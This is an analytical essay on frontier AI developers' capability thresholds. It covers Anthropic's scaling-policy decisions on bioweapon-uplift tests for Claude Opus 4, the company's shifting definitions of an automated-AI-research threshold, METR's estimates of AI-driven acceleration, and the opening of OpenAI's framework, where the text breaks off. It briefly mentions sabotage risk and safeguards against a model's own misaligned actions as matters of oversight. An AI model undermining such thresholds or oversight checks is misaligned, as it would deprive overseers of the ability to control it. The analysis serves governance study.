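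### From a sixfold buffer to "sufficiently far"

The rule behind the decision dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, of September 2023. Anthropic named its tests in advance and added a sixfold safety buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A model that only just clears the buffer would need the equivalent of six times as much training compute to reach the dangerous level. If a developer retests at every fourfold increase, the interval in later versions of the policy, that model will still be a factor of 1.5 short at the next tests. Anthropic roughly estimates that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a sixfold gap closes in about six months.

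Testers can apply the buffer only if they know which score marks the danger level and how quickly scores rise with compute. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

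The version that took effect that month dropped both the buffer and the prespecified tests. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, gives the reasons. Predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but the new wording is harder for outsiders to check. They could in principle verify that a company had kept to a sixfold buffer, but "sufficiently far", the phrase that replaced it, has no number attached, and the company itself decides whether a model qualifies.

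Under the new rule, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. It had to argue compellingly that it had identified the most likely and consequential threats, provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. Little remained of the buffer except the informal forecast of progress before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company would be "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction".

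The burden of proof was therefore on Anthropic, but the standard was weaker than "ruled out" suggests. Anthropic had to find the model "unlikely" to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in ways of improving a finished model. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers any probability up to 33 per cent. The demand for strong evidence suggests a stricter standard, so careful readers could disagree about whether a 20 per cent chance of reaching a threshold would be low enough.

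### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic calls the threshold at issue CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. That help is measured against what those people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. A model that crosses the threshold needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and theft of the model by most non-state attackers.

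Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, meaning that a model that does badly on them is below the threshold. A good result establishes much less, because it only removes a reason for thinking the model safe. To show that a model has crossed, Anthropic uses harder rule-in tests, which typically involve trials with people. Anthropic's system card covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. It reports these results for the CBRN-3 threshold:

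| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
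| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Complete success for one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It passed the rule-in mark on one virology task and fell into the middle zone on the other, where Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation. It did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considers those hand-graded scores unreliable. The image questions no longer distinguished between models, since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days probing the models and reported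 substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

### The uplift trial

Anthropic tied its conclusion most directly to the trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent (± 13), the Opus 4 group 63 per cent (± 13), and the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent (± 11). Dividing each assisted score by the control score gives the uplift factors of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 under the same updated rubric. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical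 failures.

Taken at face value, 2.53 is within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic nonetheless judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3. The small groups support that judgement. If *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the standard errors of the control and assisted averages (25 and 63 for Opus 4), the relative error of the uplift factor is approximately

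$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_0}{25}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s_1}{63}\right)^2}.$$

Anthropic published the "±" figures without defining them. The table below gives the probability that the true factor is above 2.8 under three possible meanings of "±". It assumes nine people in each group, errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and no other evidence.

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 above 2.8× | Sonnet 4 above 2.8× |
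|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 29% | 0.5% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error of the average | 43% | 20% |

Whichever meaning is right, the figure for Opus 4 is well above 5 per cent and below 50. On this trial alone, a company would have put the safeguards on under a 5 per cent rule-out standard but not under a "more likely than not" standard. But the figures are only a rough guide to whether the model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic had called 2.8 the top of the acceptable range, not the point at which danger begins, and a written plan is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

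The upper limit, five times the control score, is harder to make sense of because it may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies' tests for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control score is 125 per cent. If the rubric stops at 100 per cent, the highest possible factor is 4. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as a sign of significant risk, but if this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too. In that case, the trial could have indicated low risk or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown significant risk. In a reply quoted in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, someone writing as one of the testers concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that they measure uplift in several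 other ways.

Ho and Berg also found it unclear where the factors of 2.8 and 5 came from. Anthropic attributes them to its threat analysis and has not published the rubric, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But few other developers have published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no human uplift trial at six other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Ho and Berg mention one for Meta's Llama 3.

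### "We cannot clearly rule out"

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed the capabilities threshold" but could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

The adverb attached to "rule out" varies. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic says it could not "conclusively" rule out ASL-3 capabilities, and a later account of the decision says it could no longer "confidently" rule out help to people with basic scientific training. "Conclusively" seems to require near certainty, while 90 or 95 per cent could be enough for "confidently". The trial left the odds so uncertain that the choice of adverb made no difference to the decision on Opus 4. It would matter for a model with a 3 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold.

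Anthropic's accounts also differ on whether its policy required stronger safeguards or only allowed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the public announcement, states that the policy requires them if Anthropic has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Two paragraphs later, it says the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Version 2.2 of the policy supports the stricter reading, since "we will act as though" is a commitment.

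According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put enhanced safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. Anthropic had already planned for the result when testers reported that they could not rule out the danger. The case shows a company following its rule when it was prepared to do so, so it is weaker evidence of how the rule's wording would affect an unprepared company.

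Acting on the doubt also let Anthropic release Opus 4 while it continued testing. Anthropic observed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. Having to settle that question first would have delayed the release.

### Why Anthropic ruled out the next threshold

Once Anthropic treated Opus 4 as past CBRN-3, its policy required it to check the next threshold, CBRN-4, which is the ability to substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme. As a working definition, Anthropic asked whether a model could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state bioweapons team. It concluded that Opus 4 was far below this level. It also placed the model below its threshold for automated AI research, a finding that Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) repeats.

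Anthropic based the CBRN-4 judgement on three kinds of evidence:

- **Creative biology questions.** Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. There was no measured human baseline and no clear pass mark, and Anthropic counted the result only as weak evidence.
- **Computational biology tasks.** On four of the six tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark, which is evidence that they lack the dangerous ability. On one of the others, half of the outputs from the two new models were above the mark. Some high scores came from published answers the models had found or remembered, and not from the analysis the task was meant to test.
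- **Expert questioning.** One specialist spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of the model that lacked safeguards. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place but thought the model unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree, and about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7.

On paper, both judgements used the same standard, because Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to show that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Yet the evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 was thinner than the evidence that had failed to rule out CBRN-3. It included no human trial and only one specialist's opinion, and some of it came from questions that Anthropic itself called hard to interpret.

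Different starting probabilities could justify this. Suppose a danger counts as ruled out when its probability falls below 5 per cent. A tester who starts at 40 per cent needs a reassuring result that is about 13 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A tester who starts at 8 per cent needs a result only about 1.7 times as likely, which a weak test can provide. Turning entry-level biologists into the equivalent of an elite state team is far harder than helping a novice, so a low starting probability was reasonable for a model that still made critical errors. But the conclusion then depends largely on that starting probability, which Anthropic did not publish.

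Also, if developers judge each new model safe because it is only slightly better than its predecessor, a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any single comparison revealing it. Anthropic raised this problem itself and therefore declined to treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence. The specialist's reassurance depended on the same kind of comparison.

The decision on Sonnet 4 also suggests that judgement counted for more than the published thresholds. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 for that model even though it scored above 50 per cent on both virology tasks, which was too high to meet the rule-out threshold. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but a model can score between the two thresholds, where the danger is neither ruled in nor ruled out. The uplift factor of 1.70 supports the decision, as does Deloitte's finding that Sonnet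 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. However, the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released.

### When tests cannot rule anything out

A rule-out standard depends on tests that can exclude a danger when it is absent. If no available test can do that, either the standard requires safeguards on every model regardless of its test results, or the company loosens what it counts as ruled out and the standard no longer constrains it.

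Ho and Berg give reasons to take this objection seriously. Models scored near the top of most public biology benchmarks. A low score on such a benchmark is reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret because the questions omit most of the complications of real work. The companies' tests also barely covered practical laboratory skill and access to a suitable laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

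When developers add safeguards therefore depends partly on how hard the tests are. If Anthropic had relied only on the image questions, it would have had to act on Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten the experts. If novices using Opus 4 had clearly failed a realistic laboratory trial, Anthropic might have released the model without ASL-3.

The precaution can still be justified despite this. Under Anthropic's rule, poor tests count against the developer, which gives it a reason to build better ones. The cost formula requires only a rough probability, not conclusive tests. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, acting is right when a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10 per cent, a miss must be more than nine times as bad. Even someone who discounts the trial heavily, because of the critical failures and the missing laboratory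 work, could accept those ratios for a weapon capable of starting a pandemic. A false alarm would also have done fairly little harm. The main addition for users was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a narrow range of biological information, and Anthropic expected them to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests.

The objection applies more strongly to the word "provisional". Anthropic said that it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but to reach that conclusion it needed a test that could rule out the danger. It had no such test in 2025, and its laboratory trial was inconclusive. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models with this ability. The safeguards have in effect become lasting, without a published finding on whether Opus 4 needed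 them.

The objection matters most when acting on doubt would have serious consequences for the developer. Doubt about CBRN-3 meant releasing the model with safeguards that were ready, but doubt about CBRN-4 would have blocked the release, because version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model past one threshold only after confirming that it was sufficiently far from the next. Anthropic could not have added the CBRN-4 safeguards because it had not yet specified them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that one justification for the 2026 rewrite of the policy was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Nothing published shows that this incentive influenced the judgement on Opus 4, but it was greatest at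 CBRN-4, where the tests were weakest and Anthropic had the most room for judgement.

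## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, reworded from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for AI systems that do AI research. The company reasons that if such systems greatly sped up AI progress, all the other dangers in the policy could develop very quickly. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 below this threshold. It has since rewritten the definition three times. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest model had.

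The table shows the versions that changed the definition.

| Version | What must be true | How sure Anthropic must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Safeguards apply unless Anthropic can show that the model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, or it can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | As in 2.0 |
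| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year | Anthropic must "determine" that it could |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI is progressing twice as fast as it would without AI's help | Anthropic must determine that one of these holds. For the pace of progress, it must "observe or expect" a doubling, find it "plausible" that automation explains much of it, and think the trend "could" bring more acceleration |
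| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen without AI's help | As in 3.1, but more acceleration must seem "likely" |

The 2024 and 2025 versions put the burden of proof on Anthropic, as in the decision on Opus 4, so inconclusive evidence would have placed a model above the research threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model meets the threshold when Anthropic determines that it does, so inconclusive evidence now leaves it below.

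Version 3.0 also dropped the lower of the two levels, which covered the automation of entry-level research. Anthropic said it might make sense to add thresholds that were earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards, but it had not done so by version 3.4. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but would not necessarily cross one now.

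### Asking the staff

Anthropic judged Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, under the older rule, where the relevant threshold was full automation of an entry-level researcher's job. By then the models had mostly saturated Anthropic's automated tests of research skill, scoring too near the top for the tests to rule out that ability, so the company turned to surveys of its own staff.

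Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to how Anthropic used the survey for Opus 4.5. The company would treat the model as below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put its uplift at less than threefold. Greenblatt pointed out that both conditions could hold even if there was a large chance that the model was past the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought it could do the job, that alone would be a lot of evidence that it might.

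An example shows why the share of votes is a poor guide to the probability. Suppose that half the staff would say yes if the model could really do the job, and that 5 per cent would say yes by mistake if it could not. If 4 people out of 16 say yes, that result is

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^4\left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^{12} \approx 4.5$$

times as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it. Someone who started at 10 per cent should move to about 33 per cent. Three quarters of the staff said no, and the probability still tripled.

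A lower bar has a drawback too, because some people will misread the question or overrate the model after a good week with it. The next table gives the chance that a random survey of 16 people would set off an alarm under three possible bars. Under a majority rule, the alarm goes off once eight people say yes, because "no" then has no majority.

| Share of all staff who would say yes | Alarm at one yes | Alarm at four | Alarm at eight |
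|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 99% | 60% | 3% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 60% |

If a yes from 5 per cent of staff is just noise, acting on a single yes would cause a false alarm more than half the time. The majority rule almost never causes one, but it would miss a 25 per cent share 97 per cent of the time and a 50 per cent share 40 per cent of the time. About four out of 16 looks like a better compromise, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm for this threshold. Greenblatt proposed that the bar should probably be lower, but did not give an exact figure.

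He agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.5, which he thought was very likely below the threshold. But his confidence came largely from outside the system card. He assumed that the model had not jumped far ahead of its predecessors, and he drew on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and build harder tests from tasks that take a person a week or more.

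### What zero out of sixteen can show

In the final count of the Opus 4.6 survey, none of the 16 staff members thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so the argument about majorities did not arise. This is more reassuring than a narrow majority, but the small sample limits what the result can rule out.

If a share *q* of all the staff would say yes, and the answers are independent, the chance that 16 people all say no is (1 − *q*)¹⁶. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

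$$(1-q)^{16}=0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 1-0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

Although none of the 16 thought the model was good enough, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could therefore plausibly think so. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, Anthropic would need 59 people who all said no. A single yes among the 16 would have raised the limit to about 26 per cent.

Treating the answers as independent is generous, because colleagues use the same tools, discuss the same failures, and may know what answer the company expects. If 16 connected answers contain only as much information as five independent ones, the limit rises to 45 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the answers are people's first ones. If a company asks only those who said yes to reconsider, a final count of zero is weaker evidence.

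All of these limits apply to the share of staff who hold an opinion, and that opinion could be wrong. Researchers know the job well, so they are better judges than most outsiders. But they may not have tried to make the model do a whole job unaided, so they could underestimate it, as testers can when they make little effort at elicitation.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about the risks from a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 rather than rely only on its judgement that the model fell short. It had promised such a report for every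 frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The result resembles the Opus 4 decision, but the formal finding is different. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed a threshold, whereas it declared Opus 4.6 below the threshold and did much of the extra work anyway. The difference probably mattered little for Opus 4.6. It would matter more for a threshold with more burdensome consequences, because a company can withdraw a safeguard it volunteered. Two weeks after the note on Opus 4.6, version 3.0 replaced the rule that had made the question awkward.

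### Productivity and progress

The threshold in version 3.0 was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean that AI doubles either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace.

In the policy's numerical example, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much compute as the year before and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not 18-fold.

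Researchers who work twice as fast would not produce that. Suppose their work affects only the algorithms, and that doubling their productivity doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. The algorithms then become 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3, while compute still grows 3-fold:

$$9 \times 3 = 27 = 9^{1.5}.$$

That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year. To reach 81 without extra compute, the algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, as much as they normally do in three years. This calculation is also optimistic about how much higher productivity speeds up progress, because researchers need computing time for experiments and the easiest improvements run out. If doubling productivity raised the pace of algorithmic progress by only 40 per cent, overall progress would be 1.2 times the normal rate.

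A developer could therefore cross the threshold much earlier under the productivity reading than under the other. The productivity reading would also have been much easier to test with a staff survey, since employees can at least guess how much faster they work. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model sped them up by as much as 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

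Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also changed the baseline for measuring progress. Version 3.0 compared progress with the pace in a past period. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year in that period, so doubling the pace would have required growth of more than 1,200-fold in a year. Version 3.1 compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This better captures what AI adds, which is what matters, but nobody can observe that rate. On its website, Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, while the changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

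### Three degrees of certainty in one definition

Version 3.4 offers two routes to the threshold. The replacement route requires models that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration route has several conditions, which the policy runs together in one long sentence:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
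- It must be "plausible" that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
- Continuing the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration.

Each condition has its own standard of evidence. "Observe" requires a measurement, while "expect" requires only a forecast. "Plausible" is the weakest standard, and it favours caution here because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the speed-up. "Likely" makes the threshold harder to meet, since a reader using the IPCC's scale would take it to mean at least a 66 per cent chance of further acceleration. All three conditions must also hold together, which makes the threshold harder still to meet.

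The policy's wording of the acceleration route isn't fully consistent. It introduces the route as a speed-up "for reasons that likely relate" to automation, but the detailed condition requires only that this explanation be plausible. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that automation was the main cause could find the threshold met under the second wording but not the first. The detailed version presumably governs, because Anthropic presents it as the test for whether such an acceleration has occurred.

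Anthropic explained the July changes with a case in which AI progress would slow down without AI's help, and AI assistance only just makes up for the slowdown. If the fastest earlier pace was 10 points a year on some index of capability, the pace without AI would now be 5, and the actual pace is 10, then AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise be. The company could therefore have met the main condition of version 3.1, but it does not meet that of version 3.4, which would require 20 points a year. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

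That is a sensible account of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI systems could be responsible for half of all progress at the company without crossing the threshold. Another threshold in the policy, for AI systems with the access and ability to commit sabotage, covers part of that danger. The July wording also made the research threshold harder to meet by adding a second comparison and changing "could lead to" to "seems likely to lead to". The company's measurements were moving towards the threshold at the time. In the changelog, Anthropic attributes the revision to issues raised in discussion and describes the threshold as difficult to operationalize. Nothing published shows that Anthropic changed the text to avoid finding that the threshold had been met.

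### From 1.5 to nearly 2

After Anthropic removed entry-level automation from its policy, its 2026 assessments relied more on trends across models. In its August risk report, it estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Under version 3.4, if the fast progress of 2025 happened without much help from AI and lasted for three model generations, it becomes the pace that would have to double to meet the threshold.

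Anthropic reached a similar judgement for its next major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if the trend itself is not accelerating.

Later estimates were higher, though none amounted to a sustained doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times from the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4.5, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

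After working with Anthropic's internal data from August to October, METR made its own estimate using Anthropic's index of benchmark results. It found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included unreleased models. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

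The central estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but the interval extends far above it. If the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being above 2. A company applying a "more likely than not" standard would conclude that it had not reached the required pace. Under a 5 per cent rule-out standard, it would have to treat the pace as reached, and no feasible improvement in the index would change that while the estimate stayed near 1.9. The estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. More automation of research could instead make the estimate too low.

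METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. That seems more than enough for "substantially attributable", but it creates a problem with the comparison to a world without AI's help. If 80 per cent means the share of the extra pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would have been 1.18 times the old rate. The actual pace is then

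$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times what it would have been without AI. On a strict reading of version 3.4, with the same 80 per cent share, the overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 times before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. But on that reading the separate condition about attribution would be almost redundant, since the comparison would already isolate AI's effect. Anthropic may therefore have meant a looser baseline, such as a projection of the earlier trend, in which case an acceleration of 2 is enough. The choice between these readings moves the threshold further than any of the disagreements about the data.

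### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August assessment. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement, "by less than a factor of 2", was literally true but would also have fit a figure of 1.2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

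Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July, which is compatible with calling a crossing plausible. The change in wording to "determine" makes a large difference here. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have needed a convincing argument that it was sufficiently far from the threshold, which is hard to make when an independent reviewer with access to the data thinks Anthropic may already have crossed it. Under the 2026 rule, the researchers' leaning is a reason to leave the finding as it is.

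Individuals disagreed too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

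Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The objection to publication is especially serious for this threshold, because a detailed explanation of what makes research faster also shows others how to do it.

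### Met by expectation

Anthropic changed its finding within days of METR's report, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November, the company told investors in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold, but stressed that it had not designated any current model as past it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In the next filing, dated 10 November and quoted by Zinner, Anthropic stated that it had now met the threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

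In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that after METR's report Anthropic could not confidently deny that its use of the model was accelerating progress enough to meet the threshold. He acknowledges that METR's 1.9 figure is for a later internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close. His argument is also stronger against a confident denial than against the hedged one Anthropic published.

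The two documents can both be right because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. If the policy didn't mention expectations, the company would have to wait for a trend to appear in benchmark results, by which time the underlying research would be months old. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Because the danger is itself an acceleration, a standard that requires observation will tend to miss it.

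"Expect" is also a very loose standard. It suggests a probability above 50 per cent, but the policy gives no figure or time limit, so a company would meet the condition whether it expected a doubling next quarter or in five years. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration, or when Anthropic expects it, and that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models. Readers know what Anthropic decided but have little basis for judging whether it decided too early or too late. A forecast such as "we put the chance of a doubling by June at 70 per cent" would have told them much more, and they could have checked it afterwards.

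It is also unclear which rules apply when the threshold is met by expectation. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold, and parts of the policy rely on that term, including the commitments to delay and the rule on outside review of risk reports. But the acceleration route describes the pace of progress at a company, which no single model has to cause. If the company has met the threshold and Mythos 5.2 has not, Anthropic may have no highly capable model yet. The commitments to delay partly allow for this, because some of them also apply when such a model is imminent. The minimum requirement for outside review does not, because it applies when a heavily redacted risk report "covers" highly capable models. Anthropic could still seek a review, as it did with METR in August, and its plans for this threshold include one. On 30 November it announced a 14-day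 wait before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but version 3.4 of the policy contains no such waiting period.

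## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" designations, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has also classified models as reaching a threshold before it knew whether they did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains no explicit provision for doubtful cases. The framework covers three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each. A "High" model would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one would create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

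| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
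| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The Critical level for self-improvement asks for a fivefold speed-up, where Anthropic's research threshold asks for a doubling.

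A High model needs stronger security in all three categories. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. In cybersecurity, it needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so a Critical designation required it to "halt further development" until it did.

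### How sure OpenAI has to be

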